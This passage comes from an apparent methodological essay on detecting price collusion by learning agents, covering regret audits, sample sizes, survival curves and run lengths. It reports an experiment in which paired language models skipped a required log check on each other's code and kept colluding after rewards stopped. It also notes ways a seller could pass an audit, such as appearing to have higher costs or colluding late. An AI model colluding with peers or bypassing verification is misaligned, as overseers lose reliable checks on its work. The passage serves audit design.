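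The audit measures calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more in the same periods, given what rivals charged then. If two agents always charge 1.92 in the standard market, either could have earned 0.074 more per period by charging 1.66, so its regret is 0.074. Regret is zero when both charge the Bertrand–Nash price. The calculation ignores how a rival would have responded later, so an agent that keeps its price high to avoid a price war fails the audit, as does one that has never tried 1.66.

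The auditor cannot observe what the seller would have sold at other prices, and has to estimate it from periods in which the seller charged them. The seller must therefore give every price some minimum probability in every period and keep a record of the probabilities. Hartline, Long and Zhang prove that the following number of periods is enough:

$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

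Here k is the number of allowed prices, p̄ the highest of them, π̲ the minimum probability of each price, α the accepted chance of a wrong result and ε the margin of error in regret.

In the standard market with 15 prices up to 1.97, the formula requires about 118 billion periods for a 5 per cent chance of error, a minimum probability of 1 per cent and a margin of 0.037, which is half the gain from undercutting the monopoly price. That is far more data than any simulation discussed so far. Even an agent that always priced at random would need about 3 billion periods. The formula guarantees accuracy under very general conditions, so a real audit might need far less data, and Hartline, Long and Zhang name tests that need less data as a goal for future work.

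The extra exploration also makes pricing more random. If a seller must choose each of 15 prices with a probability of at least 1 per cent, 15 per cent of its choices are random. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the need to try every price. For prices that the seller avoids, the auditor assumes the highest regret that the data allow. A seller can then pass without randomly trying every price, provided that its data rule out large missed profits.

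A seller can also pass an audit by appearing to have higher costs. In the standard market, where the unit cost is 1, charging 1.92 against a rival at 1.92 would be the best choice for a firm with a unit cost of about 1.53. Hartline, Wang and Zhang audited Q-learning agents that had reached high prices. They found high regret if the auditor knew the agents' costs fairly precisely, but low regret if the auditor allowed for much higher costs.

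An audit can also miss late collusion, because averaging over a long record can hide it. If two agents compete for the first 80 per cent of the audited periods and charge 1.92 for the rest, their average regret is only about 0.015. An honest program that is still learning may have the opposite problem and show high regret early on. Auditing successive shorter windows would help with late collusion, but each window would contain less data. Hartline, Long and Zhang leave open whether an audit could run continuously, without a fixed end.

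### Getting more out of each run

The easiest improvement is for researchers to publish the full price path of every run, which they have already recorded. Readers can then see whether a high final average comes from steady prices or from prices that were still falling. Averaging the paths across runs would hide some of this, because rising prices in one run can cancel out falling prices in another.

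A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet reached collusion at each period, and it accounts for runs that end before collusion appears. In the pricing pilot by Cahyono, three of five pairs met the definition of collusion, in periods 13, 21 and 23, and the other two had not done so when the run ended at period 30. The share without collusion falls to 80, 60 and then 40 per cent, and the curve ends there. The three observed times average 19 periods. If onset times were exponential, the best estimate of the mean would be the total periods spent waiting divided by the number of onsets, 117/3, or 39 periods, so ignoring the unfinished runs would make collusion look about twice as fast.

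The curve's usefulness depends on how onset is defined, and in this pilot the definition mostly marked when prices fell from the ceiling. Researchers should choose the definition before they see the data and report how often prices later leave the collusive range.

Another check is whether prices still show a trend at the end. If they scatter independently around a straight line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimated slope over n periods is about

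$$\sigma\sqrt{12/n^3}$$

Suppose prices rise by 0.0005 per period, which would take them from the Bertrand–Nash to the monopoly price in 900 periods, and σ is 0.05. The standard error of the slope estimated over the last 50 periods is also about 0.0005, so the rise would usually be missed. Over 200 periods the standard error is 0.00006, and the rise would be obvious. Real prices are rarely independent from one period to the next, which makes slow trends harder to detect, and a flat stretch doesn't prove that prices have settled.

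Researchers can also start a test from a saved point late in a run and change the conditions. Cahyono did this with pairs of language models that checked each other's code. A rule required each model to see a complete log before accepting the other's work, but the log never fitted into the message channel. The models were rewarded for correct verdicts and began to accept each other's work without a complete log. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point.

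When the agents then learned that the rewards had stopped, the pairs still colluded in 56, 100 or 97 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. When Cahyono also wiped both agents' memory, the pairs never colluded. An agent's history can matter more than its current incentives, so a test that starts with fresh agents may poorly predict the behaviour of agents that have been in use for months.

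The same method did not work well for pricing. Fresh agents did not start at competitive prices, so Cahyono could not tell lasting collusion from inertia. Supplying two different histories would help. One group of pairs could receive a history of 100 periods at 1.80, a second group could receive 100 periods at 1.47, and both could then run for 50 more periods. If both groups moved towards 1.80, a longer run would probably end there too. If each group stayed at its starting price, the supplied history would be determining the price, and researchers would still need ordinary runs to learn which history the agents produce on their own. Invented histories may also contain patterns that real agents would never create.

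Deviation tests at several dates can show whether retaliation develops before or after prices rise. For language models, they take more computation than the other remedies. Testing at four dates, with ten repetitions at each, takes 1,600 periods if every repetition consists of a 20-period run with the price cut and another without it. The original run takes 300. An evaluator could reduce the number of periods by testing at the end first, and testing earlier dates only if that test found retaliation.

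### Choosing a run length

There is a good case that short tests are enough for language models, because pairs of similar models usually reached high prices within about 100 periods. If agents price high from the start, a test doesn't need 1,000 periods to raise concern. Longer runs are also slow. The 1,000-period runs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* took two to three days, so at the same speed a year of hourly prices would take two and a half to nearly four weeks.

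Agents can also fail in other ways during long runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description by the research group Epoch AI of a benchmark from Andon Labs, notes that a run can span many millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The benchmark is designed to test whether agents stay coherent for that long. If an agent raises its price in the tenth simulated month, it may have learned to collude or lost track of its costs. A solo run of the same length, similar to the competence test in *EconEvals*, would help distinguish the two.

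But the argument for short tests is based mostly on markets with two sellers. With four sellers, prices took several hundred periods to settle, and with five they did not settle within 1,000. Some high prices also fell only after about 200 periods, so a short test can show collusion that would not have lasted.

For two similar language models, 300 periods therefore seems a reasonable minimum, and 50 is too few to support a finding of no collusion. Markets with four or more sellers need at least 1,000 periods. A full run with Q-learning agents takes seconds, so there is little reason to stop before the agents have settled.

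An evaluation should also run until the agent has set as many prices as it would set for a firm before something resets its behaviour, such as a switch to a new model with an empty history.

| Use | Prices set before a reset |
|---|---|
| One price a day, reset every six months | About 180 |
| Nine prices a day, reset every year | About 3,300 |
| One price an hour, reset every year | 8,760 |

A 300-period test more than covers the first case but covers only the first 12 days of the last. Replacing the model does not fully reset the agent if the new model inherits the old price history. Replacing only one firm's agent may not be enough either. In Cahyono's code-checking experiment, collusion often returned when one agent was replaced and the rewards continued.

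Evaluators should not tell the agents when the run will end, unless a real firm would tell its own. In theory, a known final period undoes collusion in this market. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both firms cut their prices then. That removes the threat of punishment in the period before, and so on back to the start. It is unclear whether language models reason this way. When Fish, Shephard and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts at a purchasing task, it did not consistently explore more, and its scores fell slightly, though not significantly.

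When full-length runs are too expensive, researchers could run ten pairs for 300 periods and continue three of them, chosen at random, to 1,000, for a total of 5,100 periods instead of 10,000. If prices changed substantially in any of the three, researchers would need to add a warning to the 300-period results or run a longer test. If prices didn't change substantially in any of them, researchers could conclude only that such late changes probably affect fewer than about 63 per cent of pairs. They would have to extend more runs to reach a stronger conclusion.
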